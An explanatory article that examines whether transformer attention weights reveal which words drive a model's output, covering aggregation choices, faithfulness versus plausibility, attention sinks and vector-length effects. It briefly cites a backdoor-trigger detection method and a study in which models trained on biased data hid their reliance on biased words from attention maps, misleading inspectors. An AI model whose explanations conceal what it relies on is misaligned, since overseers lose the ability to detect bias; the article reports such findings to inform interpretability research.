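# Attention weights and the words people consider important: evidence on attention as an explanation of transformer outputs

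## What attention weights are and what it would take for them to explain an output

Transformers, the neural network design behind BERT, GPT, Llama and most other current language models, process text by repeatedly passing information between words. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes to set how much of the information gathered at one word's position comes from another. Researchers and software tools often draw the weights as a heat map, with darker shading over the words that received more weight. Many readers take the map to show which words mattered for the model's output.

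Someone who reads attention weights as an explanation of an output is making two separate claims, that a person would also pick the heavily weighted words as important and that the model's output depended on them. Both can be tried out on an invented restaurant review: "The food was cold, but the staff was wonderful." A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative would probably label it positive.

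### How a transformer computes the weights

The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or special markers that the software adds. The review has nine words, a comma and a full stop, so it becomes eleven tokens if each word stays whole. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that run in parallel and compute their own weights. The first transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had six layers in each of its two halves and eight heads per layer.

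Inside a head, the vector at each position goes through three learned matrices and comes out as a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve to compare positions. The value is the content that a token passes on. To find the weights for one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every token's key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each of these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key (64 in the original model, so the divisor was 8). The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Last, the head multiplies each value vector by its share and adds them all up. With Q, K and V for the matrices that stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the whole operation is:

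$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores, because the dot product of a query and a key has variance d if their entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would make the softmax gradients too small to learn from.

A single row shows the arithmetic. Take only the clause "the staff was wonderful", and suppose that one head, working from the position of "wonderful", arrives at these scores:

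| Token | Score after division by √d | e raised to that score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| staff | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 |
| wonderful | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| was | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The third column adds up to about 65.7, and each weight is the token's entry divided by that total. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so "staff" has twice the score of "wonderful" but more than seven times the weight. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of −6, −8, −9 and −10 would give the same four weights, even though all four tokens would be poor matches. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the weights have to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. According to one widely discussed account, the excess weight collects on tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks.

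The tokens a position can draw on depend on the type of model. Encoders such as BERT read a text in both directions, so the position of "cold" can take in information from "wonderful" later in the text. Decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama read left to right and predict the next token. They set the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of 0. Each position can therefore draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so "cold" cannot take in information from "wonderful". The original transformer had both an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder to generate the translation.

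After attention, each layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the vector already at each position. A small network then processes each position separately. The next layer starts from these mixed vectors, so by the upper layers the vector at "staff" may hold a good deal of information about "wonderful", and a weight on that position applies to the whole mixture. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, count this among the main reasons not to treat attention as a measure of word relevance, because the weights describe one point in the computation and leave out the rest of the path from input to output.

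### From thousands of weights to one score per word

A heat map over a sentence shows one shade per word, but no single value in a transformer corresponds to that shade. For the 11-word review, an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads computes 144 tables of weights, each with 11 rows and 11 columns. That makes 17,424 weights, even without special markers, and whoever draws the heat map has to choose how to reduce them to 11 shades.

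One decision is which layer to take the attention weights from, and it can affect results considerably. The 2026 paper *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* uses attention weights to set how much each token of a response counts when a model learns from preference data. Weights from the first and last layers led to better benchmark results than weights from the middle ones, and the last layer did best. This shows that layers are not interchangeable, although it tests the weights' usefulness for training and not directly whether they explain outputs. Methods such as attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one estimate, avoid the choice but include the layers that did worse here.

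A plain average of attention weights over heads counts every head equally, but heads can contribute unequally to the output. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) measures how much each head adds to its layer's output in a classifier, and reports that a few heads dominate while most contribute little.

Researchers also choose which positions to measure attention from. Encoders used for classification usually put a special marker in front of the text and derive the label from the marker's final vector, so many researchers use the marker's row of the attention table, which holds the attention from the marker to each word. In a decoder, the nearest equivalent is the row of the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. Other researchers use the table's columns, each of which holds the attention one token receives from all positions. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025),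 a method for detecting hidden triggers planted in language models, averages all heads and layers, sums each column, and calls the result "attention importance".

Each row sums to 1, but column totals can vary, and in a decoder they are skewed towards the beginning of the text because more positions can attend to earlier tokens. If every position spread its weight evenly over itself and the tokens before it, "cold", the fourth token of the review, would receive a total of about 1.19. "Wonderful", the tenth, would receive about 0.19, because only two positions can attend to it.

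Even with the layer and the row settled, the way of combining heads can change the order of the words. Here are invented weights from two heads, both read from the marker's row, with all other tokens at zero:

| | cold | but | staff | wonderful | Highest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | wonderful |
| Head 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | cold |
| Mean of the two | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.275 | but |
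| Maximum of the two | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | cold |

When the two heads' weights are averaged, "but" ranks first, although it ranks first in neither head. Someone publishing a map from the same weights could therefore show any of three top words, depending on whether they used the first head, the second, or the mean.

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, counted ways to turn attention weights into an explanation. One can average the heads, multiply them or pick any single one, and do the same with the layers. One can then take the marker's row, the marker's column, or the mean or maximum of each column. With H heads per layer and M layers, this gives (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible explanations, or 784 for a model with 12 of each. The count leaves out the choice of whether to add or average the scores of the pieces when the model splits a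 word such as "wonderful".

Some disagreements between attention weights and other explanation methods remain however the heads are combined. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) warn that the mean and the maximum over heads can give very different explanations. In their sentiment example, both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but five other methods, which use gradients or altered inputs, did not. Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a word counts for or against a label. A map of weights shades "cold" and "wonderful" in the same colour, even though "cold" counts against a positive label and "wonderful" counts for it. Mylonas and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out the softmax step to allow negative values.

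Studying attention weights requires access to the model's internals. A company that offers a model only as an online service normally returns text, perhaps with some probabilities, and doesn't release the model's parameters. Evidence about attention therefore comes from models whose parameters are available, such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. Gradient-based saliency, the usual alternative for scoring words, requires the same access.

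### Where the habit came from

People interpreted attention weights as explanations before the transformer existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention to a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, and trained it to translate English into French. For each French word, the network computed weights over the English words. The researchers plotted these weights as a grid and wrote that it shows which positions in the English sentence "were considered more important" for each translated word. In one grid, "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne". The weight for "zone" was on "Area", and the weights for the next words moved backwards through the English phrase. These weights match intuition strikingly well, but the figure covers only four sentences.

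In translation, at least, one can check the weights against the word pairs that a conventional alignment program finds. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) made that comparison and reported that attention may produce alignments that match neither the program's output nor intuition. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) also found mismatches, and attributed them to weight on context words that influence how a word is translated but are not its counterpart. By that explanation, the weights are useful to the network even where they don't match words with their translations.

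*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea closer to today's heat maps. It describes a recurrent network trained to predict ratings from reviews, with one attention score for each word within its sentence and one for each sentence. The paper calls the word score a "normalized importance weight", and its coloured reviews highlight "delicious" and "amazing". In Yelp reviews with the lowest rating, the weights on "good" were mostly low, and they rose with the rating. The results also give a reason for caution, because most of the performance did not need learned weights. A version that gave all words and sentences equal weight reached 67.0% accuracy on the 2013 Yelp reviews, against 68.2% with learned weights.

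Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and showed heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. People continued to read attention weights as explanations, even though transformers lack the single score per word that had made this easy in recurrent networks. Bastings and Filippova suspect that much of the appeal is that attention happens to supply one number per input, and an explanation in terms of words needs one number per word.

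### Importance, faithfulness and plausibility

In this field, "important" can mean at least three things. It can refer to the attention a word receives, which is internal to the model and depends on the choices above. It can refer to the word's effect on the output, such as how far the probability of "positive" falls when someone deletes "wonderful". It can also refer to the word's importance to a person reading the review. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the dispute that began in 2019, which is largely about whether the attention a word receives is a good guide to its effect on the output.

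Which words people consider important has to be measured separately, and the two main methods are quite different. In deliberate highlighting, annotators read the text, know the label or choose it, and mark the words that justify it. For the review, most would presumably mark "wonderful", and perhaps "staff" or "but". Eye tracking records where readers look and for how long, without asking them for reasons. Readers will also look at "food" and "cold", because they need the whole sentence to understand it, and they can spend longer on a long or rare word even if it has no bearing on the label. A set of attention weights could therefore match reading times but not highlights, or the reverse. Bibal and colleagues list a third approach, in which people rate finished attention maps and so have already seen the answer they are judging.

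*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. A faithful attention map must highlight the words the output depended on, while a plausible one must highlight words a person would accept as the reason for the output.

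Suppose a classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting "wonderful" lowers this to 0.88, while deleting "staff" lowers it to 0.35, because most of the training reviews that mentioned staff happened to be favourable. A map that shades "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful, and would reassure a reader while hiding the flaw. To repair the classifier, a developer needs the faithful map, which shades "staff" and so looks like a mistake.

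Bibal and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind. Pruthi and co-workers trained several networks, including BERT, on gender-biased data and penalised attention to pronouns and similar words. The networks kept using those words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, and people who inspected the maps wrongly believed the models were unbiased. The consequences could be worse in court. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

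Human approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. If people knew how the model reasoned, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shades random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with shaded content words and would make better decisions, even though the shading has no connection with how the system reached its answers.

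Tests of faithfulness have to rest on assumptions instead, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature. Some researchers assume that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently has failed. Others assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, and expect similar explanations for them. Heat maps need the stronger assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Under this assumption, researchers can test a heat map by deleting the darkest words and checking whether the output changes. However, words often don't contribute independently. In the review, the effect of "but" depends entirely on the two clauses it joins, and a single shade over the word can't show that.

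These assumptions are better for refuting an explanation than for confirming it. Any explanation simplifies, so someone who looks long enough will find an input for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

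## Where attention goes: counts by type of word

The simplest evidence about attention weights is a count of which tokens receive them. In most transformers that researchers have examined this way, a large share of the attention goes to tokens that no reader would mark as important, including markers that readers never see. An unedited heat map would therefore highlight many of these tokens, but the counts can't show what an output depends on.

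### Markers and punctuation in BERT

BERT's software adds a classification marker at the start of the input and a separator marker after each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the base-sized BERT on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each with two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. For each of the model's 144 heads, they averaged the attention to each type of token. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to the classification marker, heads in the middle layers to the separators, and heads in the last layers to periods and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token segment, its two separators would together receive about 1/64.

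Four heads instead gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention widely, typically giving no single word more than 10%. Attention from the classification marker, which many researchers use to explain a classifier's label, was also widely spread in the last layer. Its entropy was 3.89 nats, the same as for an even spread over about 49 tokens. However, Clark and colleagues studied BERT before any further training on a labelling task, and such training could concentrate the marker's attention on fewer tokens.

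*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined versions of BERT that had received such training and sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types. In "vertical" maps, most positions attend to the same few tokens, mainly the two markers. In "diagonal" maps, they attend to the previous or next token. The other three types are maps that combine these two patterns, maps with block patterns, and "heterogeneous" maps with no simple pattern. According to the review *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), fewer than half of the heads were heterogeneous, which puts an upper limit on the share that could capture structure beyond neighbouring tokens and separators. Many of the other heads attend mainly to neighbouring words rather than to markers.

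Clark and colleagues suspected that BERT treats these tokens differently because they are common. The markers appear in every input, and periods and commas are the most frequent tokens after "the". *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) supports a link between the vertical pattern and how often tokens occurred in BERT's training data, and reports a similar pattern in RoBERTa, a later encoder. But Clark and colleagues give no separate count for "the", so their study can't show whether frequency alone makes an ordinary word attract attention.

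### The first token in decoder models

In decoders, attention goes mostly to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named this phenomenon the "attention sink", measured attention from the last token to the first in 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In every layer except the bottom two, the first token's average share of that attention was often more than half.

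Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned this observation into a count of heads. For a text of T tokens, they averaged the weight that the first token receives from all positions:

$$\alpha_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1}$$

Here A with the subscripts i and 1 is the weight from position i to the first token. A head has a sink if this average exceeds 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens. If every position spread its attention evenly over itself and the earlier tokens, the average would be about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no principle singles out 0.3, and that longer texts tend to give lower counts. These are the shares of heads with a sink on the first token:

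| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most heads kept their sink when the input was random tokens, so the sink doesn't depend on the text's meaning. It disappeared in Mistral and LLaMA when the input was one token repeated, because those models then compute the same vector at every position, which makes the first token indistinguishable from the rest. Training the LLaMA models to follow instructions made little difference, and even a model with 14 million parameters had sinks.

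Su and colleagues, in their survey of more than 200 studies of sinks, instead define a sink as a token that receives more than τ times the average total attention per token, with 1,000 as an example value of τ. Each row of weights sums to 1, so the average total is 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With τ set to 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore can't contain a sink, even if every position gives all its attention to the first token. Gu and colleagues' definition is much more useful for short texts.

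The survey also reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token frequently receives the most attention in 98% of heads. This figure appears to come from *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract uses similar wording. The body of that paper states the result more precisely: the first token ranks highest in up to 98% of pairs of a position and a head. In GPT2-Medium, tested on web text, the first token ranked highest in 76% of pairs and received 52% of all attention. Both numbers are needed because a token in a long text can rank first with only a small share of the attention.

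More recent decoders behave similarly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the last token, where the model makes its prediction, in short prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Averaged over all layers and heads, the start marker and the last token together received 79.5% of the attention in Llama-3.1, 78.0% in Mistral, 70.3% in Qwen3, 68.0% in Qwen2.5, 67.9% in Gemma-2 and 63.9% in OLMo-2. The other words, including "not" and "amphibian", shared the remaining 20 to 36%.

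### Why the weight collects there

The leading explanation starts from the fact that a head's weights must sum to 1. Suppose a head in a decoder has learned to link pronouns to nouns. The restaurant review "The food was cold, but the staff was wonderful." contains no pronoun, so this head has nothing useful to add, but softmax still produces weights that sum to 1. If all eleven tokens had the same score, the head would add an average of their contents to the vector at the final full stop, and this would be noise in the input to later layers.

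Training can avoid the noise by making one token a default target for attention. This token needs a high score from nearly every position and a value vector so small that attending to it adds almost nothing. If the first token scores 6 and the other ten score 0, the first receives 0.976 of the weight and the rest share 0.024. If a relevant token then scores 9, it receives 0.95 and the first token's weight falls to 0.05. Kaul and colleagues point out that the first token suits this role in a decoder because it is the only one every position can attend to.

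Clark and colleagues had proposed the same idea for BERT's separators, describing attention to them as a "no-op" (no operation). In one head, the objects of verbs attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator. Clark and colleagues also computed how much a small change to each attention weight would change BERT's training loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, the effect of such a change to that attention becomes very small. Slightly more or less attention to a separator therefore hardly changes BERT's output.

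They considered a rival explanation, that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If so, separators should attend to the whole passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to themselves and each other. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) nevertheless defends this explanation. It traced what each head takes in back to the input tokens and concluded that separators store general context, which heads pick up in the middle layers. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that, in models that process images as well as text, the first token carries global information that shapes the output. The gradients are evidence against a large role for the separators in BERT as a whole, but they measure only the effects of small changes and don't rule out that some heads read useful context from the separators.

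Experiments that change how models are trained give stronger evidence that softmax is involved. Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models that differed only in the softmax function. Their version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i)=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

With the modified softmax, the weights sum to less than 1, so a head can give almost no attention to any token. The share of pairs in which the first token ranked highest fell from 53% to 2%, and its share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%, with no loss of performance. In another run, Kaul and colleagues kept the ordinary softmax but let the first ten tokens attend to each other in both directions. The fifth token then dominated instead of the first, which fits the idea that the first token normally dominates because of its position.

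Gu and colleagues reached a similar result by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight independently. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss on held-out text rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought the sinks back.

They also tested whether the token that heads attend to by default has to contribute little to the output. In one small model, they gave each head an extra key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in 73% of heads, and performance stayed the same. When they instead gave the key a large fixed value vector, so that attending to it changed the head's output, the sink largely moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that sinks absorb attention because they contribute so little.

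A sink can be necessary even when it contributes little. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports that performance drops sharply when software discards the first tokens of a long text to save memory. The pronoun example shows why. Without the default, the weight on each of the other ten tokens would rise from 0.002 to 0.1, and the noise would return.

### One mechanism in GPT-2, others elsewhere

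*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, gives its first token such high scores. Each head in GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query. A token's score therefore includes the dot product of the query bias with the token's key, which is the same whichever position is attending. A token whose key points in the same direction as the query bias gets a higher score from every position.

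The first token gets this bonus because of its position. GPT-2 adds a learned position code to each token's vector. The small network in the first layer turns the code for position 1 into a vector with three extremely large entries. The key matrices of later layers then turn those entries into keys that line up with the query bias. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already linked such extreme entries to attention in LLaMA2-7B, where tokens with them get slightly positive scores while many other scores are negative.

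To check this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered the model while it processed 300 inputs from film reviews, mathematics problems and program code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average weight on the first position from the second half of each text, over all heads in layers 4 to 11:

| Change to the model | Average weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
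| Give position 1 the position code of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove all position codes | 0.099 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip the small networks in all layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the key-matrix columns for the three extreme entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Erasing the word left the sink intact, but changing the word's position code almost removed the sink. Some attention remained on position 1 after several of the other changes, so the three parts don't explain the whole effect.

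Many other models have sinks but lack these parts. Llama-type models often have no query bias, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in 20% of heads in a small model with no position codes, about the same share as with the usual codes. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different models produce sinks through different circuits, and that a remedy designed for one architecture may fail in another. They explain how GPT-2 produces its sink, but not why training leads to it.

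The sink's location can also vary. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports sinks on punctuation and other special tokens instead of the first token in Transformer-XL, an older model trained on consecutive blocks of text. Gu and colleagues moved the sink by placing the same fixed token second or third in every training text.

### A translation model, and what filtering does

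The most detailed breakdown by type of token comes from *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026), a study of the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Mutisya and Mugane measured cross-attention, the attention from the translation being generated to the source sentence, for 1,000 English sentences translated into four African languages. The model's input also includes a language tag and an end-of-sentence marker.

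| Translation into | End marker and other special markers | Language tags | Punctuation | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| Kikuyu | 86.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Somali | 82.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Luo | 85.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.2% |

Almost all of the attention to special markers went to the end marker. Language tags and punctuation, which the researchers had first noticed in heat maps, together received only about 4 to 5%. In translations into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, ordinary words received 17 to 20%. The paper's numbers are inconsistent, as one passage gives the language tag 40 to 45% of the attention and another gives ordinary words 30 to 35%. The breakdown by type is more credible because it accounts for all of the attention in each language.

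Mutisya and Mugane then set the weights of all markers, tags and punctuation to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. They compared the attention over each sentence with an even spread, using cosine similarity, which is 100% when two sets of weights have the same proportions. Filtering raised the similarity from 36.7% to 70.7% when the model received the correct translation as it went along, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when it relied on its own output. This increase is unsurprising, since one of the removed tokens had held about 80% of the weight. It doesn't show that the remaining weights match the word pairs a translator would draw. The evidence for that is the researchers' own inspection of the filtered maps, which they found linguistically plausible.

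Filtering also magnifies small weights. For Kikuyu, ordinary words held 9.4% of the attention, so rescaling the overall average would multiply their weights by more than ten. Mutisya and Mugane rescaled each head separately before averaging, and this can change the ranking of the words. Consider two invented heads:

| | End marker | food | staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
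| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average first, then filter | – | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Filter first, then average | – | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Head 1 gives the words almost no attention, so its slight preference for "food" barely affects the result if the heads are averaged before rescaling. If each head is rescaled first, Head 1 counts as much as Head 2, and "food" ranks highest. *A Primer in BERTology* raises the more basic objection that conclusions drawn from the words alone are not warranted if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs.

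### Are the top tokens punctuation or function words?

The counts provide good evidence that attention maps highlight special markers, weaker evidence that they highlight punctuation, and hardly any that they highlight function words. People often say that the maps highlight "punctuation and function words", which leaves out special markers.

In BERT's middle layers and in NLLB-200, special markers receive most of the attention. In decoders, the first token, often a start marker, receives most of it. Punctuation receives the most attention in some of BERT's last layers and in Transformer-XL, but only about 3% in NLLB-200. Su and colleagues report that decoders have additional attention sinks at places including periods and line breaks. Gu and colleagues note that these additional sinks vary between models and have no fixed position.

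None of these studies shows that function words as a group receive more attention than content words. Mutisya and Mugane count "the" and "of" as ordinary words, and ordinary words together received 9 to 17% of the attention in their four African languages, so function words can't have received more than that. Su and colleagues mention sinks on words with little meaning but don't count how often function words rank first.

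In a decoder, a function word can receive the most attention merely because it is the first word. GPT-2 models don't need a start marker, so the first token of the restaurant review would be "The", and an average map would probably shade it darkest. If the review began "Wonderful staff, but the food was cold", the darkest word would probably be "Wonderful". That map would look far more sensible, but the cause would be the same, because the sink in GPT-2 depends on position rather than on the word. Repetition can have a similar effect. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a repeated "the" receives about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token of a normal sentence, and that a small set of neurons causes both effects.

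Which words receive the most attention also depends on the layer and on whether the weights are averaged. Scores for Llama-2-7B that Su and colleagues reproduce show mostly local attention in the first two layers and concentration on the first token after that. In an average over all heads and layers, a marker or the first token will usually have the highest weight. A single head may instead attend to grammatically related or neighbouring words, and a map that hides the markers may show almost any word with the highest weight.

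### Models built to avoid sinks

Developers have begun to design models that avoid attention sinks. Su and colleagues describe gated attention, used in Qwen3-Next, which multiplies a head's output by a factor that depends on the input, so the head no longer needs a sink to contribute nothing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which absorbs surplus attention much as an extra token would. Fu and colleagues subtract a learned amount from each weight after the softmax and set negative results to zero. At its starting value, the subtracted amount removes every weight that is no larger than it would be if attention were spread evenly.

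These changes could make maps easier to interpret. When a head can give low weights to every token, its map shows when it is idle, and the remaining weights don't have to be scaled up as they are after filtering. In the model of Fu and colleagues, almost 60% of the weights were zero on average, and they describe the attention as better aligned with semantic relevance. However, they evaluated only perplexity (how well the model predicts text), accuracy on benchmarks, and how much attention goes to the first token, and didn't compare the weights with people's judgements of which words matter.

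Kaul and colleagues likewise tested softmax-1 on perplexity and on how well the model performs after compression, and Gu and colleagues compared loss. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) comes a little closer to testing whether attention goes to the words people consider important. In an artificial task with only one relevant token, heads with softmax-1 concentrated more on that token than heads with ordinary softmax. However, the researchers set the relevant token when they built the task, whereas in a restaurant review people would have to choose it. None of these studies compares the resulting attention maps with words that people chose, so they don't establish that removing sinks brings attention closer to human judgement.

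## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

A token can receive most of a head's attention and add almost nothing to the head's output, as attention sinks do. Weight and contribution can also differ for more general reasons that follow from the transformer's mathematics, but each applies only under certain conditions.

### Each weight multiplies a vector

After adding up the weighted value vectors, a head applies an output matrix that converts the sum into the form the rest of the model uses. Both steps are linear, so applying the output matrix to each value vector first gives the same result. The head's output at position i is then

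$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where α is the weight from position i to token j, and f(x) is the token's value vector after the output matrix. The size of a token's contribution is therefore its weight times the length of this transformed vector.

Suppose that, in the restaurant review, a head gives the comma a weight of 0.80 and "wonderful" a weight of 0.15. If the comma's vector has length 0.1 and the vector for "wonderful" has length 2.0, their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.30. "Wonderful" therefore contributes almost four times as much as the comma, even though its weight is less than a fifth as large.

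Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in the base-sized BERT, using the Wikipedia data that Clark and colleagues had used for their counts. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean, so the weights alone are not enough to measure each vector's contribution. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied weights by lengths, the markers, periods and commas no longer appeared dominant, and their contributions were generally small.

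This is because tokens with high weights often had short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification marker and −0.25 for periods and commas, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. These results support the view that attention to separators is a way for a head to do nothing. Fu and colleagues report a similar pattern in decoders, where the sink token's value vector has a much smaller variance than those of other tokens.

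In BERT, rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while their attention weights were hardly related to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words such as "the" mainly by giving them short vectors, which a map of attention weights can't show. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German–English translation model and found that weight times length gave more accurate word alignments than weight alone.

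Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If "cold" and "wonderful" contribute equally long vectors in opposite directions, both get a high score even though their contributions cancel out. A long vector can also point in a direction that has no bearing on the output. Direct logit attribution, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies to decoders, accounts for direction by calculating how much each input position adds, through each head, to a particular next token's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. Unlike an attention weight, the result can be negative. However, it includes only a head's direct effect on the logit, not its effect through later layers.

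### Upper layers attend to mixtures of words

How far the vectors in upper layers become mixtures depends on the balance between attention, which brings in content from other positions, and the residual connection, which preserves what was already there by adding a layer's input to its output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated what share of the result comes from other positions. The answer depends heavily on which parts of the attention block the calculation includes:

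| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual connection assumed to supply half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus layer normalisation (a rescaling of each vector) | 18.8% | 16.2% |

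According to the fullest calculation, on average more than four fifths of the vector a layer produces at a position comes from the position itself. Judging by the average attention weights alone, almost all of it would come from the context. In BERT, the share from context ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

Small additions from other tokens accumulate over BERT's twelve layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure how much a small change to each input token would change the vector at each position, and converted the results into shares. A token's median share of the vector at its own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

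The 30.6% after one layer seems to conflict with the much larger share that Kobayashi and colleagues found for the position itself. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies add up the context. Suppose a token's own part of the vector has length 1, and 57 other tokens each add a vector of length 0.04, all at right angles to each other. These 57 vectors add up to a vector of length 0.30, so the context's share is 23%. Adding their lengths separately, as Brunner and colleagues do with gradients, gives 2.28 and a share of 70%. The studies also measure different things, since the gradients include the effect of the feed-forward networks (the small networks that process each position after attention) and the vector lengths don't. Neither figure directly measures how much of a word remains at its position.

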